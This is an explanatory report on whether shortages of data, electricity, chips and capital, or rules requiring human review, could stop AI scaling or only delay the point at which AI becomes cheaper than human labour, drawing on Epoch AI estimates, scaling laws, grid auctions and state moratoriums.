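# Can limits on data, energy or capital stop the scaling of AI, and can rules on its use slow the replacement of workers?

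## What is growing, and what would it mean for it to stop?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved over the past fifteen years largely because developers have used more computer chips, electricity, data and money each year to train and run it. Researchers call improving AI this way scaling. All of these inputs are limited, and a shortage of any one could slow or end their growth. Governments could also restrict the use of AI without limiting its development, for instance by requiring a doctor or a lawyer to check what it produces. It is an open question whether either kind of limit could prevent AI from becoming cheaper than human workers or would only delay it.

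### Training, inference and what goes into them

A chatbot or an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm corrects the numbers whenever the model predicts badly. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and in pre-training it learns to predict the next token. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for example by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems.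 Both stages count as training, and the total computing work they use is the model's training compute.

Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or do work. A developer pays for training once per model but for inference every time somebody uses it, so whether AI can undercut a particular worker depends most directly on the cost of inference. For most of the past decade, gains in performance came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that more of the gains now come from post-training and from letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps take extra computing power each time the model is used. A developer can therefore improve performance by spending more on either training or inference.

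OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research, with training counted as research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute whose databases on models, chips and data centers are a standard reference on scaling.) Final training runs use only part of the research half. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments.

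Scaling draws on chips, electricity, data, money and methods. Better methods, known as algorithmic progress, reach the same performance with less computing power, so they can partly make up for shortages of the other inputs. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that the most effective new methods have been those that let developers use more computing power, and cites some evidence that researchers need computing power to find them. Developers also need good methods to benefit from greater scale. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained its model Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, yet Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method.

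### How fast, and how large

Training compute, the size of a training run, is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Epoch AI's study estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a factor of 5 a year, with a range of 4 to 6. At a factor of 5, compute doubles about every five months and has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

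Grok 4, from 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and would need some 16,000 years to do the same work. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so the record rose about 24-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

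These numbers are less certain than they look. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also acknowledges that information on the leading companies' models has been scarce since early 2025. The true record for training compute at the end of 2026 is very probably above Grok 4's, but the companies have not published it.

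Data centers are harder to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. The capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Epoch AI attributes the fivefold annual increase to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips. By its figures, training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives a little over 5. On this rough division, most of the growth has come from developers spending more, which makes the trend unusually exposed to a change of mood among investors.

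The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. *AI in 2030* estimates that each run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is running, which is why training runs have been able to outgrow the chip supply. They can keep doing so for some years, but not forever. A given stock of chips can also do more than it used to. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

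More computing power has so far kept producing better models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reports that the company's models got better at predicting text unusually fast during 2026. The essay attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and in smaller part to AI helping with its own development. Epoch AI projects that if the growth in training compute continues, the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times the compute used to train the leading models at the time of the projection.

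### When AI becomes the cheaper worker

The crossover is the date at which AI does a given kind of work at lower total cost than a person, at equal quality. The word "total" matters here, because the price of running the model is only one of the costs. For a single task, AI has passed the crossover when

c + w·r + e < w·t

The right side is the cost of a person doing the task, where w is the person's hourly cost and t is the hours the task takes. On the left, c is the cost of computing power, r is the hours a person must still spend instructing the AI and checking its output, and e covers all other costs, such as set-up and undetected errors.

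Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose an analyst paid $50 an hour takes two hours to write a report, at a cost of $100. If an AI drafts it for $4, the analyst spends half an hour checking it ($25), and set-up and errors add $11, the total is $40, and the task is past its crossover. Now suppose a law requires the analyst to be present for the full two hours. The AI route then costs at least $104, and while the law stands, no fall in the price of computing can make it cheaper than the analyst working alone.

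Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Once AI can do a task, human time and errors therefore soon cost more than the computing. This is one reason to think rules on the use of AI could slow the replacement of workers, because they act on a cost that does not fall by itself.

The date will vary by occupation, depending on wages, the consequences of a mistake and the amount of physical work. For some work it may never come. *What happens when AI surpasses humans?*, a Spectator article by the head of an AI company, predicts that live music, professional sport and chess will keep their value because people do not pay for them for their efficiency. Part of the quality of such work is that a person is doing it, so AI cannot match that quality at any price.

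A whole economy has no single crossover in the strict sense. The most useful definition is the date by which AI is cheaper than people for most paid work, measured by wages. A stricter definition would require AI to be cheaper for practically every job, and a person can be confident that the first date will arrive but doubt that the second will. Under either definition, displacement, the loss of paid work by people because AI does it, comes after the crossover. It depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households once it exists, and the speed of diffusion is disputed.

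### A halt, a slowdown and a change of direction

Discussions of "the end of scaling" tend not to distinguish between a halt, a slowdown and a change of direction, which would affect workers very differently.

A halt means that training compute stops growing. AI could still improve, since developers could find better methods and train new models with the computing power they have. Epoch AI warns that growth of 4 times a year cannot last much longer without an economic transformation, but it sees no reason to expect a "wall" in progress, because even flat spending would add chips for years and the chips would keep getting better.

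One model below the trend does not show that growth has stopped. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI points out that the company's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training and experiments.

If growth in training compute slows but doesn't stop, compute still reaches the same level, only later. At 5 times a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes 4.3 years. At 2.5 times a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power are growing, it takes 7.5 years. If spending stopped rising and only the chips improved, by 1.5 times a year, it would take about 17 years. AI's capabilities would be delayed less than its computing power if methods improved in the meantime.

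At least one mild slowdown may be close. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018. Developers could compensate for the limit by using more chips at once.

In a change of direction, resources may keep growing, but people build or adopt a different kind of AI, such as tools that make workers more productive rather than agents that do the whole job. Shifting computing power from pre-training to post-training does not count, because the product is still a general-purpose model aimed at the same work. The distinction matters for policy because a slowdown gives workers more time before the same outcome, whereas a change of direction could lead to a different one.

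Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research.

### Limits on building, limits on use, and the claim in dispute

A limit on building AI restricts which models exist. It can be a shortage, as when a developer cannot get enough electricity, or a decision. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes in the essay on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) that developers agree not to train models beyond a set level until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. A limit on use, generally called deployment regulation, instead governs where and how people may use models. The most important such rule for workers is the human-review requirement, which says that a person must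 check, approve or be present for work done by AI.

The scaling of AI and its use to replace workers are separate in principle but affect each other. A shortage of chips restricts inference as well as training, so it can hold back the use of models that already exist. Strict rules on use could also limit scaling unintentionally. Investors pay for larger models because they expect AI to take over valuable work, so if the law barred AI from enough of that work, money for the next model would be harder to raise.

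The claim to test is that shortages and rules delay the crossover by years but do not prevent it. How long each limit would delay it is an empirical question. Whether anything could stop the crossover, or change what kind of AI arrives, is more contentious. Evidence of delays does not settle this second question, because a series of delays is consistent both with an inevitable crossover and with the early years of a permanent limit.

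Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the claim most forthrightly in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company whose business is the full automation of the economy, and argue that barriers to a technology this useful "only delay the inevitable". The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the crossover is near, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts projected. Luke Drago replies directly to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that the path is not fixed and that people can choose which technologies to advance first.

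## Can AI run out of data to learn from?

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold each year. If larger models need more text, developers will eventually run short of it. Whether that could hold back the crossover depends on how soon it happens and how good the substitutes for new text are.

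### Why larger models need more text

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

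L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols on the right are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited training text. Enlarging the model reduces only the second term, so a developer who keeps adding parameters without adding text eventually gets little improvement for the money.

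Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same computing budget, it outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that learned from 300 billion tokens.

Two rules of thumb are now standard, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives both. A developer needs about 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

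C ≈ 6 × N × D

If a developer trains a model with N parameters on 20N tokens of text, the training compute is 120N² floating-point operations. The number of tokens needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times as many tokens.

In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Setting C to that value gives about 41 trillion parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, a little over 800 trillion tokens. The largest training sets known at the time held about 15 trillion tokens.

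The ratio of 20 is approximate. It is lower for higher-quality text, according to research cited in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Many developers use up text faster by going far above the ratio, because a small model with extra training costs less to run than a large one.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the supply of text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024. In the revision, they estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. Pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, average about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Their central estimate for the indexed web was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the page count, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

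Epoch AI's 2024 study used a figure of about 500 trillion tokens of web text (its summary gives the figure in words, but its calculations use tokens) and projected that this stock would grow by half by 2030. In its central estimate, the study divided the total by five because most web text is too poor to train on, then multiplied it by five because developers can use good text several times, so the two adjustments cancel out. It also counted images and video. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which at 22 tokens per image or second amount to about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text.

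The resulting estimate was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens in 2030. The 800 trillion tokens in the example are near the bottom of this range and exceed all the text on the indexed web. Epoch AI nevertheless expected electricity and chips to run short before data.

The range is so wide because the estimate multiplies several uncertain factors. To illustrate the top end, Epoch AI assumed 2 quadrillion tokens of text, plus 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion. It doubled that to allow for growth up to 2030, discarded 80% as low quality and assumed models would train on the rest ten times, which gives roughly 20 quadrillion. The number of text tokens an image is worth is especially uncertain, with Epoch AI's range running from 2 to 290.

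If training runs grow fivefold a year, this fiftyfold uncertainty changes the date at which they would exhaust the data by only about five years. The largest run that a stock of data can support rises with the square of the stock, so the range corresponds to runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Starting from Grok 4 in 2025, runs growing at that pace would reach the lower figure in 2028 and the upper one in 2033.

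### The forecasts, and what happened next

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). Their 2024 revision, which counted well-filtered web pages as good text and allowed for repeated use, moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers trained models on more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, the shortage would come about a year earlier. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet.

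Two years later, progress has not stopped. OpenAI's chief scientist reported that the company's models got better at predicting text unusually fast in 2026, but the company has not said how much of their training data was written by people.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download, do publish such figures, and their training sets have hardly grown. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2026, *Solar Open Technical Report* gave 19.7 trillion, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* 17 trillion and *Motif 3* 12.5 trillion, while the models in *K2-Horizon* had 15 to 22 trillion. If training sets had kept growing 2.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured in *AI in 2030*, they would have passed 100 trillion by now. Models also generated much of the text in the new sets. Where developers report the split, roughly 10 to 15 trillion tokens are human writing.

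This may be a sign that good text is scarce, but it is weak evidence about the leading companies, because a project of K2-Horizon's size doesn't need 100 trillion tokens. Its largest model uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the 6 × N × D rule its pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 0.5% of Grok 4's total.

### Using the same text again

The cheapest remedy for a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with nearly 9 billion parameters, and found that up to four passes cost almost nothing. A model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion different tokens once. They describe the falling value of later passes with a formula:

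D′ = U + U × k × (1 − e^(−R/k))

D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have the same effect as the repeated text. U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and k is a constant estimated at about 15. By this formula, four passes over 100 tokens are worth about 370 fresh tokens, sixteen passes are worth about 1,050, and no number of passes is worth more than 1,600.

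Later experiments suggest that the formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that each extra pass over the data does more harm than the one before, as the model overfits. An overfitted model has learned the peculiarities of its training text and predicts other text worse. Larger models overfit sooner. However, stronger weight decay, a training setting that limits overfitting by pulling a model's parameters toward zero, reduced the harm by about 70%.

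Kim and colleagues asked how far a developer with unlimited computing power could get on 200 million tokens. They raised weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual level, trained several models independently and averaged their predictions (ensembling). They estimated that a developer using the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, even with unlimited compute. Ensembles take a lot of computing power to run, but the researchers trained a single model one-eighth the size of an ensemble to imitate it and kept 83% of the benefit. Baron, Berman and colleagues had similar success with 100 million tokens in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026). Earlier methods of training on repeated data gave worse models once compute passed a modest level, but this team's ensembles kept improving.

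If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a fivefold gain in data would delay the point when AI runs out of data by about two years. Adding the full two years to the forecasts would be wrong, though, because Villalobos and colleagues already allow for up to a fivefold gain from ordinary repetition of the data.

 

The small scale of these experiments is another reason for caution, since 200 million tokens is about a hundred-thousandth of a current training set. Training time may also be an obstacle. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could benefit from 32 passes over its data instead of 8, mainly if it learned from smaller batches of text at a time. But small batches leave less work for many chips to do in parallel, which slows training. Min's extrapolation suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion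 different tokens could need more than 20 years of training to get near its best result.

When text is very scarce, a model trained by repeating it performs well below one trained on enough fresh text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a small model that repeated 5% of the text it ideally needed averaged 43.6% on nine tests, compared with 48.4% for the same model with enough fresh text.

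### Pictures, code and private messages

Images and video account for much of Epoch AI's range, but their value for office work is uncertain. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that these could increase the public stock of data tenfold or more. It also noted that models were still worse at answering questions about pictures than about text, and it was unsure how much developers would use images and video in training. Little research shows whether training on more video makes a model better at tasks such as drafting contracts.

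The evidence for computer code is better. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text helped as much as doubling the text, even when the models were tested only on ordinary language.

Private text is plentiful too. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, enough to postpone a shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt developers will get much of it, because training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy, the text is probably lower in quality than ordinary web text, and rival companies control different parts of it.

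### Text that models write

Developers can also train models on text written by models, known as synthetic data. Quantity is hardly a problem. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year at that rate. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people would have to type eight hours a day for a year to write 70 trillion words, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

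Quality is the harder problem. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on human text, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. Unusual material disappeared first, and after several generations the output was repetitive and unrealistic, a result they called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on discarding the human text at each step. Their models did not collapse when they kept that text and added each generation's output to it. The two findings are compatible, and the second is closer to what developers do, since they have no reason to delete the human text they already hold.

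Recent practice supports the reply, at least for mixtures of human and synthetic text. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens are synthetic. For Arcee's Trinity Large, a data company generated more than 8 trillion tokens, most of them by rephrasing web pages, so people still supplied the underlying information. Solar Open's developers generated 4.5 trillion tokens to compensate for a shortage of good Korean text. All of these projects also used human writing, so they don't show that a developer could do without it.

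*K2-Horizon* describes keeping the data diverse as the main difficulty, because synthetic text on this scale easily falls into a few repeated patterns. The developers did not check most of the material and kept solutions that contained mistakes, since strict filtering would have removed too much variety.

Generating synthetic data also takes compute. Epoch AI worked through a case in which a developer uses an existing model to write the training text for a new one with ten times the training compute. The existing model must reason at length to produce good enough text, which takes about ten times as much compute per token. Even so, writing the text would take about as much compute as training on it. The developer would need twice as much compute in total, a delay of about five months if compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative because nobody had yet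 shown the method working on the largest models.

### Problems with answers that a computer can check

Synthetic data is most reliable when a computer can distinguish good output from bad. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes successful approaches more likely. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run tests on a piece of software. The developer needs problems and a way to check the attempts, but nobody has to write out the solutions.

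This kind of training needs little human-made material. According to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated trillions of tokens of practice from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter does not apply here, and training compute can keep growing while the supply of human text barely grows. This is the main reason Epoch AI concluded in *AI in 2030* that human text might run out before 2030 but that training data as a whole would not.

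It is less clear how far such practice can take a model beyond its human sources. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, surpassed the best human players of several board games by playing only against itself, but the rules of a game provide a perfect check on the result. For language models, Epoch AI cites early evidence that practice mainly strengthens abilities already within reach after pre-training. If that holds, reinforcement learning will make the supply of human text go further but won't fully replace it.

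### Where data still runs short

Much paid work has no answer that a program can check. It may take months to learn whether a manager handled a dismissal well or a lawyer chose the right strategy, and experts may still disagree. Developers can use a second model as the judge, and Epoch AI argued in 2024 that judging work is often easier than producing it. But when the judge is unreliable, using more compute to generate and select answers stops helping, usually after a 10- to 100-fold increase. On this evidence, limits on data should delay the crossover least in programming and mathematics and most in work that depends on judgment.

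Copyright affects the quality of training data more than the quantity. In 2024, US law was unsettled on whether developers could train on published text without permission. Epoch AI expected them to keep access to most of the web either way, because individual authors can rarely afford to sue and large publishers can sell licenses, as *The Atlantic*, *Time* and Vox Media had done. High-quality text, such as books and reputable journalism, was most at risk. Licenses can also restrict synthetic data. Solar Open's developers generated their synthetic data only with open models, partly to comply with license terms.

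Small languages are already short of data. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a filtered web collection yields only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. A model can apply much of what it learns from English to these languages, but it probably learns less from English about matters particular to a country, such as its law.

Data for robotics is even harder to get. A video shows a hand turning a screw but not how much force it applies, so developers have to record that data with real machines or simulate it. Epoch AI expects specialist data to matter most where models cannot learn the skill from other material and collecting the data takes special equipment. Physical work often meets both conditions.

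Office workers, too, know a great deal that they have never written down, such as which customers will accept a late delivery. More web text will not supply this tacit knowledge. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that models could learn from users' messages and from acting in the world, so developers may get some of the missing data only after firms start using AI. A rule requiring human review could add to this data, because each correction is an example of what the model got wrong.

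## Can electricity supply, or opposition to data centers, stop the growth?

In its 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before chips or data. Governments can also withhold electricity more easily than the other inputs, because a data center needs land, permits and usually a connection to a public grid. Power shortages and public opposition both became more serious in 2026, so there is now some evidence of how much they slow construction.

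### The power a 2030 training run would need

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), supplies around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and it estimated the power needed by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts with its share of cooling, networking and other equipment, so Meta's run needed 27 MW of capacity.

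The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected savings to offset much of the increase. AI chips had been doing about 1.28 times as much work per watt each year, which gives a factor of roughly 4 by 2030. Developers were also starting to calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. These are less precise but good enough for training, and they halve the power needed. Finally, a longer run spreads the same work over more days. Epoch AI assumed that runs would become about three times as long:

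5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

The factor of 3 assumes developers will be willing to train a model for about seven months, instead of Llama's 72 days. That is within the practical limit of nine months, but it is a long time to wait when methods change so quickly. If runs stayed at 72 days, the same calculation would give about 17 GW.

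A year later, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast by the electricity industry's research institute and Epoch AI, made a more cautious assumption about run length, that it would grow by 10 to 20% a year. It also assumed that work per watt would improve by 33 to 52% a year and that training compute would grow 4.2-fold a year. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in run length and in work per watt shows that power would grow about 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. The largest runs at the time, for Grok 3 and Grok 4, had drawn about 150 MW, compared with 22 MW for GPT-4. On these trends, the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI cautions that the forecast did not model the obstacles to supplying so much power and that the upper end may not be feasible.

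Construction has roughly kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which means it has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, because newer chips do more work per watt.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026. Its computing equipment, which Anthropic uses, can draw about 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2. The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If nothing bigger opens before then, the record will have taken about 16 months to double instead of ten. That would be a clear slowdown, but Epoch AI lists only projects already under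 construction. Some of the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a bigger one could still open before then.

With a fifth added for cooling and other overheads, New Carlisle can draw about 1.2 GW. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 6 GW in late 2028 and 16 GW at the end of 2029. If doubling takes 16 months, those dates become late 2029 and late 2031. A 6 GW site therefore looks attainable by 2030 even at the slower pace, if a local grid or power plant can supply it. Epoch AI doubted that one could in 2024, when it thought a single campus could probably get 2 to 5 GW by 2030 and was unlikely to get more than 10 GW.

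### What is scarce

The United States does not lack energy overall. Its power plants had a combined capacity of about 1,200 GW, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study, and produced 477 GW on average in 2023. A 6 GW training run would take half a percent of the total capacity. EPRI expects all US AI data centers together to need more than 50 GW by 2030, which would be between 4 and 5% of capacity.

Much of the unused capacity is no help to a data center, though. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and some plants are kept idle for most of the year to run on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. A grid has to meet the year's highest demand, and a data center that runs day and night adds to that peak. Grid operators are short of firm capacity, meaning plants they can count on during peak hours.

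PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, buys firm capacity by auction. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centers in the country. In the auction of July 2026, for the year that starts in June 2028, PJM (2026) secured 149,182 MW, counting capacity that some utilities arranged for themselves. This was 6,831 MW less than PJM needs to meet its reliability standard, which allows one shortage in ten years. The previous auction had fallen about 6,500 MW short, the first time the region as a whole had missed the standard. PJM will still have a reserve of 14.7%, so blackouts are not certain, but the risk is higher than it would normally accept.

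The auction price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reports that without the cap it would have been $554.72, and $776.69 around Chicago. High prices are supposed to attract new plants, but the auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, about half of what the computing equipment at New Carlisle can draw.

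Timing explains part of this, because hardly anyone can plan and build a large plant in less than two years. The cap may explain some of the rest. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment. In the previous auction, PJM turned away about 810 MW because the owners asked for more than the cap, according to PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*.

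New gas plants need turbines, and three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power) make most of the large ones. A data center also needs transformers, which reduce the high voltage of the transmission lines to a level its equipment can use. The grid operator has to study whether the lines can carry the load before the data center can connect. Getting either kind of equipment, or completing the study, can take years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a developer willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could have them three to five years after deciding to build. On that estimate, a company that wants extra power in 2030 has to commit by 2027.

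Texas has the most striking queue for electricity. Large users there had asked for 474 GW by August 2026, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The state's record demand, set in July 2026, was 91 GW, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

Developers will never build most of what they have asked to connect to the grid. The requests in Texas alone are about eight times what EPRI expects all US AI data centers to need in 2030. Asking for a connection costs far less than building, so a developer can apply in several places and use one. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* quotes a count by the research firm Modo Energy that is a better guide. It found 25 GW under construction, another 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW that developers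 had merely announced or submitted for study. The speculative requests still slow down the serious ones, because the grid operator has to sort through them all.

### Ways round the grid

A developer that cannot get a grid connection can build its own power plant. xAI ran its first Colossus data center partly on gas generators in 2025 while it waited for more power from the grid. The largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 would operate without any power from the grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). Developers that build their own plants still have to wait for turbines.

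Some companies have instead bought the output of existing plants. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and two utilities challenged the deal, arguing that it let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs. Deals like this get one data center running sooner, but they add no supply and leave less firm capacity for everyone else.

It may be cheaper for data centers to use less power in the few hours when the grid is short of it. Operators can pause a training run and resume it later, send users' requests to another site, or switch to batteries. A 1 GW site would need 4 GWh of batteries to get through a four-hour peak. In July, PJM was preparing "Connect and Manage" rules that would let data centers join the grid if they agreed to cut back when necessary. If data centers in its region could reliably cut demand by 7 GW, the shortfall in the 2026 auction would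 disappear without any new power plants. Even a site that shut down completely for 100 hours a year would lose only about 1% of its computing time.

Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, each with its own power supply. EPRI reports that operators have synchronized data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single company could assemble about 8 GW in this way by 2030, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. It assumed that US data centers would have 30 GW for AI, that the leading company would hold about a third of that, and that the company could devote 80% of its share to one run. If the total is 50 GW, as EPRI now thinks plausible, the same shares give about 13 GW. Epoch AI did not expect the data links between sites to be a major obstacle.

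Companies can also build data centers abroad. Epoch AI expects a site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates to reach the capacity of 2 million H100 chips in 2028, more than the largest known site has now.

A complete halt in new electricity supply would slow the growth of computing capacity but not end it, because chips are becoming more efficient. The efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, so an owner who kept replacing old chips with new ones could double a site's computing capacity about every two years on the same electricity supply.

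### Why high prices do not deter buyers

AI companies can outbid almost anyone for electricity, because it is a small part of what they pay for computing. Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a 2030 training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips. If the price of that infrastructure doubled, the combined cost would rise by less than a third.

Charges for using the grid matter even less. At PJM's capped price, firm capacity for one H100 and its supporting equipment costs about $200 a year, and without the cap it would cost about $340. The chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. A state levy of one cent per kilowatt-hour would add at most $150 a year per chip. Such a levy could raise money for the grid or for other customers, but it probably wouldn't keep a developer away.

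Households share the grid and cannot afford higher prices so easily. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas in November 2026, had promised to freeze electricity rates and make data center developers pay their fair share. Opponents also object to data centers' water use, noise and disruption to small towns.

### Moratoriums and audits

New York was the first state to stop approving large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, suspending state environmental permits for any data center that can use 50 MW or more. The suspension lasts until a state agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has said the study will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts data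 centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education.

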